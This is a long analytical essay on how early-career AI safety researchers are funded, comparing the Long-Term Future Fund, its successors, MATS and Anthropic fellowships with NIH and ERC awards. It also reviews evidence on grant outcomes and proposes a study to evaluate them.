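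The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), it rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023, because donations had fallen while applications had increased in number and quality. If two managers gave Dina 3.0 and 2.6, her average of 2.8 would have been enough for a grant in June 2023 but not in August. Cut-offs at NIH and the ERC also move with their budgets, but the LTFF's could change within months because it did not try to save money from good years for bad ones.

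In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, the fund's departing chair, wrote that by default only one manager looked at most applications, while she provided a second check. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, or 30 per cent, for a total of $9.1 million. In 2020 it had funded 34 of 211, or 16 per cent.

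The fund's decision times varied widely. In an earlier guide for applicants, EA Funds promised an LTFF decision within six weeks and said that three was typical. Bergal reported a median of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, because a few applicants had waited very long. Dina would probably have heard within about a month, but she could not safely have quit a job or turned down a PhD place on that assumption.

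If the fund approved her grant, Dina's pay would have been reasonable. The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered new, unproven grantees about 70 per cent of what it expected them to earn in industry. If all of Dina's $75,000 was pay, it came to $100,000 a year, which is 70 per cent of an industry salary of about $143,000.

### What happened when the grant ended

Dina would have needed a job or another grant after nine months. Adam Gleave, then one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained its approach in a public Q&A in 2020. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but it set a higher bar for renewals and would not renew a grant that was clearly not working. A researcher who failed did not have to repay anything, but she needed early results to keep the fund's support.

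The need for early results pushes researchers toward known methods, as the one-year check did in the earlier example, and a stipend of only a few months adds to the pressure. But the fund did not always rule out funding someone again after a disappointing first grant. Its fictional examples included $85,000 for a computer scientist who had used an earlier grant to study AI safety "without substantial results" and now wanted to try a more theoretical area. The fund would make such a grant only if it had enough money to return to the 2.0 threshold.

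The managers disagreed about whether people should do independent research for long. Gleave thought most would do better work with the structure and mentorship of an organisation, and wanted applicants to give a persuasive reason why no organisation would suit them. Others worried more about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which manager received the application.

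Gleave's main argument for these grants was that they could help people get hired. Employers avoid candidates who might turn out either excellent or poor, because firing people hurts morale and supervising a trial period takes time. A grant gives such a person a few months to produce work that an employer can judge. By this reasoning, a grant that gets someone hired can succeed even if her first project achieves little. Critics replied that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so scarce that many capable people would still not find one, which made long-term independent work more necessary than Gleave suggested.

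### Why the fund closed

By 2025, independent applicants could no longer count on easy access to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund tried going back to fixed rounds, setting a deadline of 15 February for the first and promising answers by 31 March. EA Funds then merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and paused its grantmaking in June and July. According to a notice EA Funds published before the pause, requests submitted after 9 May would wait until at least 1 August. Afterwards, the LTFF gave priority to registered charities and told individuals to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*.

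In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one of the departing managers wrote that the fund was ending mainly because its managers thought they could do more good in other ways and because grants to individuals had become a burden. These grants were among the ones that most excited the manager, but they were legally complicated, took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to risk. The manager had begun to judge proposals partly by how easily CEA could handle them.

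Universities handle many of these problems for NIH and ERC winners by employing them and accounting for the money. Independent researchers need someone else to do this, or must arrange their own taxes and, in the US, their own health insurance. They can apply through a virtual research institute, which administers grants for researchers working in different places. Participants in the LTFF's 2020 discussion named the Ronin Institute and IGDORE, which can also make their affiliates eligible for some public research funding. An IGDORE board member cautioned that people without a PhD or publications might still struggle to win that funding.

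### The funds that replaced it

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the LTFF's closure. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. It has a full-time head and is hiring a second grantmaker, which should avoid some of the delays caused by relying on people with other jobs.

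EA Funds describes the new fund as "tolerant of failure", and expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the money spent on the rest. It recognizes that slow decisions discourage risk-taking, since applicants who cannot wait may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. It has not yet promised a response time, and has warned that responses will be slower than usual in the first few months. The first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026.

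The new fund is less clearly aimed at independent researchers than the LTFF was. EA Funds argues that the field already has many fellowships, courses and study grants, and most lacks organisations that can employ the people they train. Individuals remain eligible, but someone who wants to work alone for six months may now compete with the founder of an organisation that could employ ten people. The fund also started with only about $1 million, enough for a hundred grants of $10,000 or six of $150,000, although it hopes to raise much more.

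The remaining LTFF money, up to three-quarters of the balance, is going mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors consider the same applications. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected them to give $15–25 million in the first round. The donors include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Individuals in most countries can apply, and if their work counts as charitable, the platform will find a charity to receive the money for them.

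The first deadline was 22 August 2026, with recommendations due by about 22 October and payment within a month after that. Anyone who misses a deadline enters the next round, three months later. Someone who applied on 23 August would wait until about 22 January for an answer and perhaps until late February for the money, six months in all instead of the three possible had they applied a day earlier. A researcher living on a six-month stipend might therefore have to apply for the next one as soon as the first begins.

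Habryka hopes to shorten the wait with direct grants. A donor gives a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget to spend without waiting for the round. Suppose a direct grantor gives Dina $10,000 and her project then wins $30,000 in the next round. The first $10,000 of that award refills the grantor's budget, and Dina receives the other $20,000. If her project wins nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget isn't refilled. Habryka wants most successful applicants in future rounds to receive some money within two weeks of applying, but expected few direct grants in the first round.

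Manifund also relies on individual judgement. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, describes it as a regranting platform, where selected people called regrantors each control a pool of money and direct it to listed projects. An applicant needs to persuade only one regrantor.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

Each evaluator on Lightcone Commons ranks projects in the order she would fund them and decides how much to give each before moving on to the next. Donors choose which evaluators to follow and how much money to entrust to them, or they rank projects themselves. When several evaluators want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets.

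Suppose one evaluator controls $3 million and would give Dina up to $40,000, while another controls $1 million and would give her up to $60,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, so the first evaluator's share is $30,000 and the second's is $10,000. The second evaluator then pays the remaining $20,000 alone:

30,000 + 10,000 + 20,000 = $60,000

Dina receives the amount that her more enthusiastic evaluator recommended. She would receive the same amount even if every other evaluator thought her project worthless, because no evaluator can block another's grant. This rule helps unusual projects in much the same way as the Villum Foundation's trump card, and it avoids the averaging that got proposal B rejected in the earlier example.

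It also gives weak projects more chances to find someone who overrates them. Suppose ten evaluators each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a particular weak project deserves money. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Limited budgets reduce the danger, because an evaluator who funds a weak project has less for the others on her list. Donors can also stop following evaluators whose choices turn out badly, though the results may take years to appear. Each evaluator earns 2 per cent of the money donors direct through her, so she gains from persuading donors whether or not her choices prove good.

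### Programmes with a mentor

Most of these funders can offer little beyond money. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that it rarely had time to give grantees detailed feedback or help them improve their work. This lack of feedback is a serious problem for researchers leaving a university, because they also lose the supervisor and colleagues who would normally catch their mistakes.

Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London in which each fellow works on a research project with an outside mentor. Fellows meet their mentor every week. A research manager also helps them limit the project's scope, overcome obstacles and plan their careers. Each session has about 25 fellows. The latest session to open for applications ran from 29 June to 28 August 2026, with an application deadline of 3 May.

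Nine weeks is too short for most research that starts from nothing, so the arrangement depends on the extension Pivotal offers strong projects, which provides up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace. This resembles the staged support that NIH gave New Innovators in fiscal 2022, but it is smaller and the first progress review comes after two months instead of three years. A fellow who wants the extension has a reason to choose a question that will show progress by August. But the mentor sees the work every week and can recognize a sensible experiment that failed, which a distant grantmaker with a one-page report may not be able to do.

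### The programmes side by side

The table compares the main grant programmes with the two best-known early-career awards from public funders.

| Programme | Money | Length | Reserved for early-career people? | Invites speculative work? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career development | Applicant proposes a budget | A few months to a full degree | No | Accepts uncertain career plans | The funder, sometimes with outside advice |
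| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | Depends on the project | No | Yes | A small full-time team |
| Lightcone Commons | Depends on donors | Depends on the project | No | If a donor or evaluator wants it | Donors, often following evaluators |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed August 2026) | $34,600 on average in 2022–23 | Often 4–12 months for stipends | No | Yes | Usually one manager, with a second check |
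| New Innovator Award | Up to $475,000 a year, plus overheads | Five years | Yes | Yes | NIH, after two stages of peer review |
| ERC Starting Grant | Usually up to €1.5 million | Up to five years | Yes | An objective, but not a criterion | Expert panels, after interviews |

Only the New Innovator Award is both reserved for early-career scientists and explicitly meant for high-risk work. The alignment programmes in the table reserve no money for newcomers, but much of what they fund suits people early in their careers. Most of the stipends the LTFF lists as examples were for students, recent graduates and people changing fields.

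Having no time limit helps people whom NIH and the ERC exclude. Chloe, who in the earlier example finished her PhD too long ago for either award, could apply to every alignment programme in the table that is still open, as could a final-year undergraduate. But without reserved money, newcomers compete directly with experienced people, and a fund can easily start to favour established applicants when money is short. The LTFF's rising threshold shows how this could happen. Its managers said that a typical request from a bright recent graduate with an unconvincing research proposal would have narrowly passed before November 2022 but narrowly failed afterwards.

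### Trusting a few grantmakers

Alignment grantmakers ask for fewer formal credentials than NIH and the ERC do. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) considers applicants with no experience of AI safety if there are other signs that they may do great work. Some of the LTFF's former managers still make grants at the ARM Fund, which uses the same scoring scale as the LTFF did. The fund is also contributing about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

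Grantmakers who give less weight to credentials have to rely more on other signals, such as a strong recommendation from someone they trust. This favors well-connected applicants, as references do in the Pioneer competition. Even a mentor's support may not be enough. The LTFF's managers described applications for 6 to 12 months of research that excited a fairly prominent mentor but not the managers themselves, and said that many of these fell close to the funding line.

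Personal knowledge can also count against an applicant. The LTFF's managers said they would think less of an applicant if they had evidence of dishonesty, or if they had heard rumors of bad behavior too minor for the movement's community health team to investigate. A funder that cannot supervise its grantees has some reason to be cautious, but an applicant cannot respond to a rumor she hasn't heard, and she has no interview panel or written review in which it might come up.

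In a comment on Bergal's account, a former LTFF manager described having become sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The manager thought the fund had recruited grantmakers from too narrow a group and that full-time staff would help. The Transformative AI Fund has taken the advice to use full-time staff, but its team is still very small, and full-time grantmakers may know less about current research than the working researchers who ran the LTFF in their spare time.

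Using one reviewer instead of a panel makes funding decisions less predictable, but not necessarily more favorable to unusual ideas. Suppose a funder sends proposal B to one of its three reviewers, chosen at random. Two of the three admire B, so it has a two-in-three chance of being funded, whereas averaging all three reviewers' scores would always lead to rejection. But using a single reviewer also helps a bad proposal that happens to impress one reviewer in three. In either case, the applicant's best response is to apply to several funders whose staff think differently. This is now easier because Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund.

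Some of these grantmakers also worry that a project could do harm, a risk that plays little part in the NIH and ERC schemes. The ARM Fund accepts a high chance of failure if success would be valuable enough, but it tries to reject projects that could do serious harm. It is particularly concerned about work that could speed up AI development or make a dangerous system look safe. Judgements about harm are hard to check because experts in AI safety often disagree about which research is harmful, and a small group with similar views may reject an idea that another group would consider essential.

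Alignment funders' clearest advantage is that they decide quickly. New Innovator applicants wait about eleven months from the deadline to the earliest start date, while Coefficient Giving aims to answer in six weeks. A chance to collaborate or a gap between jobs may not last that long. Quick decisions depend on staffing, however, and the LTFF lost much of this advantage in 2025.

### A stipend and a laboratory budget

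The LTFF's average grant in 2022–23 was $34,600, so the direct costs of one full New Innovator Award would pay for about 69 such grants. All 263 grants the fund made that year cost less in total than four New Innovator Awards would today.

The two differ in what they pay for as well as in size. The laboratory budget pays for a team, its equipment and several years of continuity, and the host institution supplies the building and administration. A stipend mostly pays one person's living costs while she finds out whether she is good at the work. Sixty-nine people with separate stipends cannot share an expensive instrument, and few of them can spend three years building a method before using it.

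Some research would gain little from a laboratory budget. The LTFF's examples included $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist, living somewhere cheap, to spend a year investigating how advanced AI models might fail. Large experiments on AI models need more money, and other funders make larger grants for them. According to *Funding*, Schmidt Sciences makes grants of up to $5 million for technical research on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI, under a call that closed in May 2026.

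Small grants work better when a funder has little idea who will succeed. If each of 69 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of a major discovery, the chance of at least one would be about 50 per cent. A single laboratory would need a 50 per cent chance to match that. This calculation supports stipends only for discoveries that one person can make in a few months. If the work needs a team, each person's chance may be close to zero, and funding more individuals would not help.

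A funder can also use small grants to decide whom to support later. After funding short projects by 69 people, it can give larger grants to those who did best, instead of committing millions to someone it has never seen work independently. The ARM Fund lists the information a grant provides among its reasons for making one. But this only works if promising researchers can get a larger grant or a job when their small grant runs out.

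## What is known about the results of alignment grants and fellowships

Published figures give only a rough idea of how often alignment grantees go on to a larger grant or a job, and are even less informative about the quality of their research. Most of these figures come from the organisations that ran the programmes, and none compares participants with similar applicants the programme rejected. The figures suggest that many participants stay in the field and publish, but they are much weaker evidence that the money enabled speculative work that would not have happened otherwise.

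### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In one outside evaluation, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) assessed the outcomes of 23 grants worth $803,650 that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He searched for the grantees' work on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum; people in the field often post on the latter two. At least two years had passed since the grants were made, so grantees had had time to produce something.

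| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The success rate depends on how one counts the six grants Sempere could find very little about. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. Leaving out the six raises the figure to 65 per cent, and if all six went well it would be 74 per cent. Sempere's own estimate was lower, at 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the 41 per cent of the money that went to successful projects. When he followed up some of the grants, he found that a few grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so grants with no public trace had not always failed.

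These ratings are not a failure rate for speculative research, because some of the money did not pay for research. The two grants Sempere described in public supported Robert Miles's YouTube videos on alignment and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere also worked mostly alone and skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He thought the modest success rate might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk, but that depends on how valuable the successes were, which he did not try to measure.

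Sempere also found that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. A funder that wanted a high success rate would therefore favor people with a track record over newcomers. He noted that this points to a model in which people first do the work for free and get paid later, and that this model has tradeoffs. An obvious drawback is that only people with savings can afford to start.

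Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private because he thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks and a bad public review could hurt them. As a result, outsiders cannot check his judgements.

His results are now mainly of historical interest, since commenters were already pointing out in 2021 that the fund had changed. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in 2026, the departing manager attributed its track record mostly to the judgement of particular people, but did not count its successes and failures. EA Funds says the successor fund's quarterly reports will cover what it supports and why, which would explain its choices but not necessarily their results. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, reported in *Support for Career Development and Transitions* that its grants to individuals for 2022–2024 totalled $6.76 million, but that figure doesn't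 measure what the recipients went on to do.

### Jobs, publications and new lines of research

More figures exist for fellowships, in which participants work with a mentor. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, now places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. It surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses, 106 of which it analysed by cohort. Anthropic, developer of the Claude AI models, has published totals for its four-month fellowship, which began in early 2025.

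These organisations report three outcomes that are easy to confuse: getting a job in the field, publishing, and opening a new line of research.

| Source | People covered | In the field | Published | New line of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | 78%, including independent researchers | 68% | Examples only |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 106 alumni, no response rate given | Inconsistent figures | 64% | Not measured |
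| MATS totals, 2026 | 446 fellows | About 80% of alumni | More than 150 papers | About 10% of alumni co-founded startups |
| Anthropic, latest totals | More than 200 fellows | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | Over 65% | Examples only |

The 78 per cent counted as "in the field" in the 2024 survey combines 49 per cent who had a job or internship in alignment or AI control and 29 per cent who were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher might have a grant for an idea that no employer would support, or might have failed to find a job.

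MATS's 2025 employment figures are too inconsistent to use. Its published table implies that 95 per cent of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models). Its written summary of the same survey gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+".

Anthropic's placement rate partly reflects its own hiring, because the fellowship serves as a trial period as well as a form of research support. Anthropic says the fellowship suits people who would be interested in a full-time role, and the company can watch fellows work for four months before deciding whom to employ. According to one of its job adverts, between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

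Publication rates depend heavily on how much time people have had to publish. In the 2025 MATS survey, which counted missing answers as negative, 77 per cent of respondents from the older cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 36 per cent of those from the latest two. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's first cohort, a group of 10 to 15 people, produced research papers. The rate for all fellows is lower, which may be partly because it includes people who finished more recently.

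What counts as a publication also varies. In the 2024 survey, the most common publication was a LessWrong post, while about a third of the 2025 respondents had a paper at a leading conference. Posts do not go through formal peer review, but they can suit speculative work better than conference papers because an author can publish an unfinished idea and get comments on it.

The evidence on new lines of research consists mostly of examples. Anthropic fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect occurred only when both models had the same base model. Few people would have predicted this result. It matters for safety because harmful traits can spread in the same way, even after researchers filter the training data.

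Marius Hobbhahn told Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving that Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without the MATS programme. He had time there to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues, he says in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). However, founding a startup does not necessarily open a line of research, since a company can sell a product based on established ideas. The examples show that these programmes sometimes support original work, but nobody has published a matching list of bold projects that failed.

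### Why placement rates say little about speculative work

Whether a grantee later gets a job is a fair measure of success for a career development grant, but a poor one for a grant that supports an unusual idea, because employers mostly hire people to help with work they already want done.

Suppose one funder trains 100 people for existing jobs, and 80 are hired. Another pays 100 people to test ideas that no employer wants. Thirty later find jobs, and three start productive new lines of research. The placement rates, 80 and 30 per cent, don't measure the value of that research. If the second funder tried to raise its placement rate, it would probably choose people whose interests matched those of employers, which would defeat the purpose of its grants.

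Nonresponse makes even the job figures uncertain. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78 per cent of the 46 per cent who replied were working on alignment, so the true share among all alumni could be anywhere between these limits:

- 0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36 per cent, if none of the others were
- 36 + 54 = 90 per cent, if all of the others were

The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to reply. MATS says its 2025 respondents were skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and it treats their answers as an upper bound on its impact.

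Selection would still be a problem if everyone replied. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, has put its acceptance rate at about 15 per cent and says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in the field. The programme added 20 people if 60 would have got there anyway, but only five if 75 would have. Kidd argues that the realistic alternative for many was to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. That may be right, but New Innovator finalists who missed out did almost as well as the winners in later R01 competitions.

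Alumni's estimates of what would have happened without a programme are hard to interpret. In 2024, 78 per cent of MATS respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but someone could choose "possibly" while believing that the paper would most likely have appeared anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says that a career development grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have entered the field eventually. Treating his current job as entirely a result of the grant would therefore overestimate the grant's effect.

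Coefficient Giving surveyed people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023, 60 per cent of 329 respondents listed an organisation or programme that Bergal's team was funding among their four most important influences. Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came through such organisations, and that knowing who ran the survey may have affected their answers. The survey also left out people who went through the same programmes and then did something else. University groups were the most common influence, named by 82 people, but how impressive that is depends on how many people attended them.

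The survey provides little evidence on grants to individuals. Its published list includes influences named by as few as five people, but personal research grants are not a separate item. Fourteen respondents named Open Philanthropy, and some of them may have meant a grant.

### The argument over independent research

Supporters of independent research value the freedom to pursue questions that employers have not chosen. Anthropic's fellows, for example, work on projects that fit the company's research priorities, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. If the field's few large employers all miss the same problem, people outside them may be more likely to notice it. The departing Long-Term Future Fund manager thought full-time grantmakers also struggle to develop conviction in overlooked or "low status" ideas.

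A grant can also help someone take a first step that would otherwise seem irresponsible. Hobbhahn received money from the fund in 2022 to do AI safety research alongside his PhD, before he joined MATS. He had worried about his finances and career stability, but with the grant "there was no excuse anymore". He was also encouraged that someone else thought he was worth betting on. Such grants are cheap and can reach people employers hesitate to hire.

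The need for such a route may be growing. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. It also found that AI automation was raising the standard for candidates.

Critics point out that independent researchers lack the mentorship and peers that MATS alumni found most useful. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. One alum called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had spent years applying for jobs in AI safety and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Adam Gleave, the former fund manager, had argued that most people would do better work inside an organisation.

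Grant income can also disappear suddenly. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help some of the fund's grantees with career transitions, but researchers cannot count on another funder to help.

Supporters can reply that fixing isolation does not require an employer. One MATS alum joined a shared office called LISA and made friends there from several research organisations, and these friends pass on information. Desk space and regular meetings would add fairly little to the cost of a stipend. But colleagues in a shared office, unlike a good mentor, have no duty to read a weak draft closely or tell someone that a project is failing.

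The shortage of jobs supports both sides. Critics of Gleave's position argued that grants may be the only way to keep capable people in the field if they cannot find posts. But if no post is likely to open later, a series of short grants may only delay a necessary career change. Kidd's claim that independent research is a worse option for many rejected applicants does not settle the matter, because it compares independent research with a good fellowship that these people could not get.

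Independent grants seem best suited to people who already know someone willing to criticize their work. Hobbhahn did, and many of the independent researchers in the 2024 survey had probably met such people at MATS. But the evidence is thin. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the accounts she published, and the alumni who complained about isolation had previously had a mentor. There is little record of people who tried independent research without any of these advantages and then gave up.

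### Do short programmes favor safe projects?

Fellowships put pressure on participants to produce results quickly. When Anthropic launched its programme, it lasted six months, and the company aimed for every fellow to produce a paper by the end. Fellows now have four months, and they choose from project ideas pitched by mentors, who help develop them. Publication rates of 65 to 80 per cent suggest that most projects have a good chance of leading to something presentable. This is weak evidence that projects are chosen cautiously, since failed projects often yield papers too.

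Researchers who need colleagues to notice their work may prefer quick, recognizable results even when no mentor sets the topic. One MATS alum had about ten ideas to pursue independently and planned to "start with the quicker, tractable ones", especially those that connected with other people's work. The alum did not want to publish something that everyone would soon forget.

A mentor can also make a project bolder. An experienced researcher may know which strange ideas can be tested in a few months, and has other projects to fall back on if one fails. The subliminal learning work came from a programme with mentors and a short deadline. One MATS alum said fellows felt free to do the research, with support from staff when they wanted it. Another complained that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took too much time away from research.

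How much a short deadline matters probably depends on how long each attempt takes. In the earlier example, trying a new method broke even after three years, with one attempt a year. If an experiment on an AI model takes two weeks, a four-month fellowship leaves time for about eight attempts. The same fellowship would be too short for a theoretical problem that needs a year of thought before anyone can tell whether the approach works. Short programmes may therefore favor questions that researchers can test quickly, which are not always the ones least likely to fail.

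Testing this would require comparing what people first proposed with what they eventually did, or giving similar people different amounts of time. The MATS surveys and Anthropic's totals do neither.

### A study that funders could run

A funder could learn much more by tracking the applicants it almost funded. The Long-Term Future Fund identified such cases and published fictionalized lists of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. The ARM Fund could keep similar records. Lightcone Commons would be harder to study this way because it has no single funding line.

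The funder would score every application and set a cutoff score before making any decisions. Applicants would agree to a follow-up and describe what they would do without the grant. Researchers could then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff. A lottery among the applicants closest to the cutoff would give a clearer answer and need not cost more, since the funder could make the same number of grants.

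Suppose a fund receives 878 applications a year, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in the year to March 2023, and 15 per cent of them, or about 130, are close to the funding cutoff. If the fund supports half of these applicants at random, it will have nearly 200 people in each group after three years. It would then have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 44 per cent in the share working in the field. Rare successes require much larger groups. The fund would need about 750 people in each to detect a rise from 3 to 6 per cent in the share who open a new line of research.

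Rating each person's work would be more informative than counting rare successes. Reviewers who didn't know who had received a grant would read the original proposals and a random selection of later work, and rate the later work's originality, quality and usefulness separately. They would also judge whether the project had become less risky than the one proposed. Letting grantees choose their best papers, as NIH's evaluators did, would hide the failures. The researchers would also need to ask everyone in the study for unpublished results, so that work like some of what Sempere found was counted.

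Existing ratings are a starting point, but they are not blind. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses mentors' ratings of the fellows they supervised. According to MATS, mentors in an earlier cohort gave an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for whether a participant should receive support to continue. Mentors know their fellows well but may want them to succeed, and they do not rate the people MATS rejected. Blinding reviewers would be difficult in such a small field, so a study could check how well it had worked by asking them to guess who wrote each piece and whether a grant had paid for it.

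MATS has enough applicants for a similar study, but it would need to choose the right cutoff. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the final stage, mostly on the basis of a combined score, and about 120 received offers. The cutoff for the final stage is a poor choice because most people just above it did not get a place. If one in ten did, and a place raised someone's chance of later success by 20 percentage points, the groups on either side would differ by only two points. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also reports that some applicants reached the final stage by other routes without meeting the required score. It would be better to compare the last person each mentor made an offer to with the next person on that mentor's list.

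Many of those who miss out will apply again or find other support. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants, about a quarter, said they had applied before. Unlike the evaluations of New Innovators and ERC grants, the study should keep people in their original groups even if they later win a place. It should also follow people for at least five years, including those who leave the field. The comparison would then estimate the effect of winning at the first attempt, which is smaller than the effect of getting a grant rather than never getting one.

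The funder could test whether short grants discourage risk by randomly giving some winners six months of support and others eighteen, with the same monthly pay. Reviewers could then see whether those with more time kept closer to their original ideas or took on harder ones. An outside team should collect the data and publish only group results, so that nobody's failed project is publicly held against them. Kidd has said he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to an internal one.
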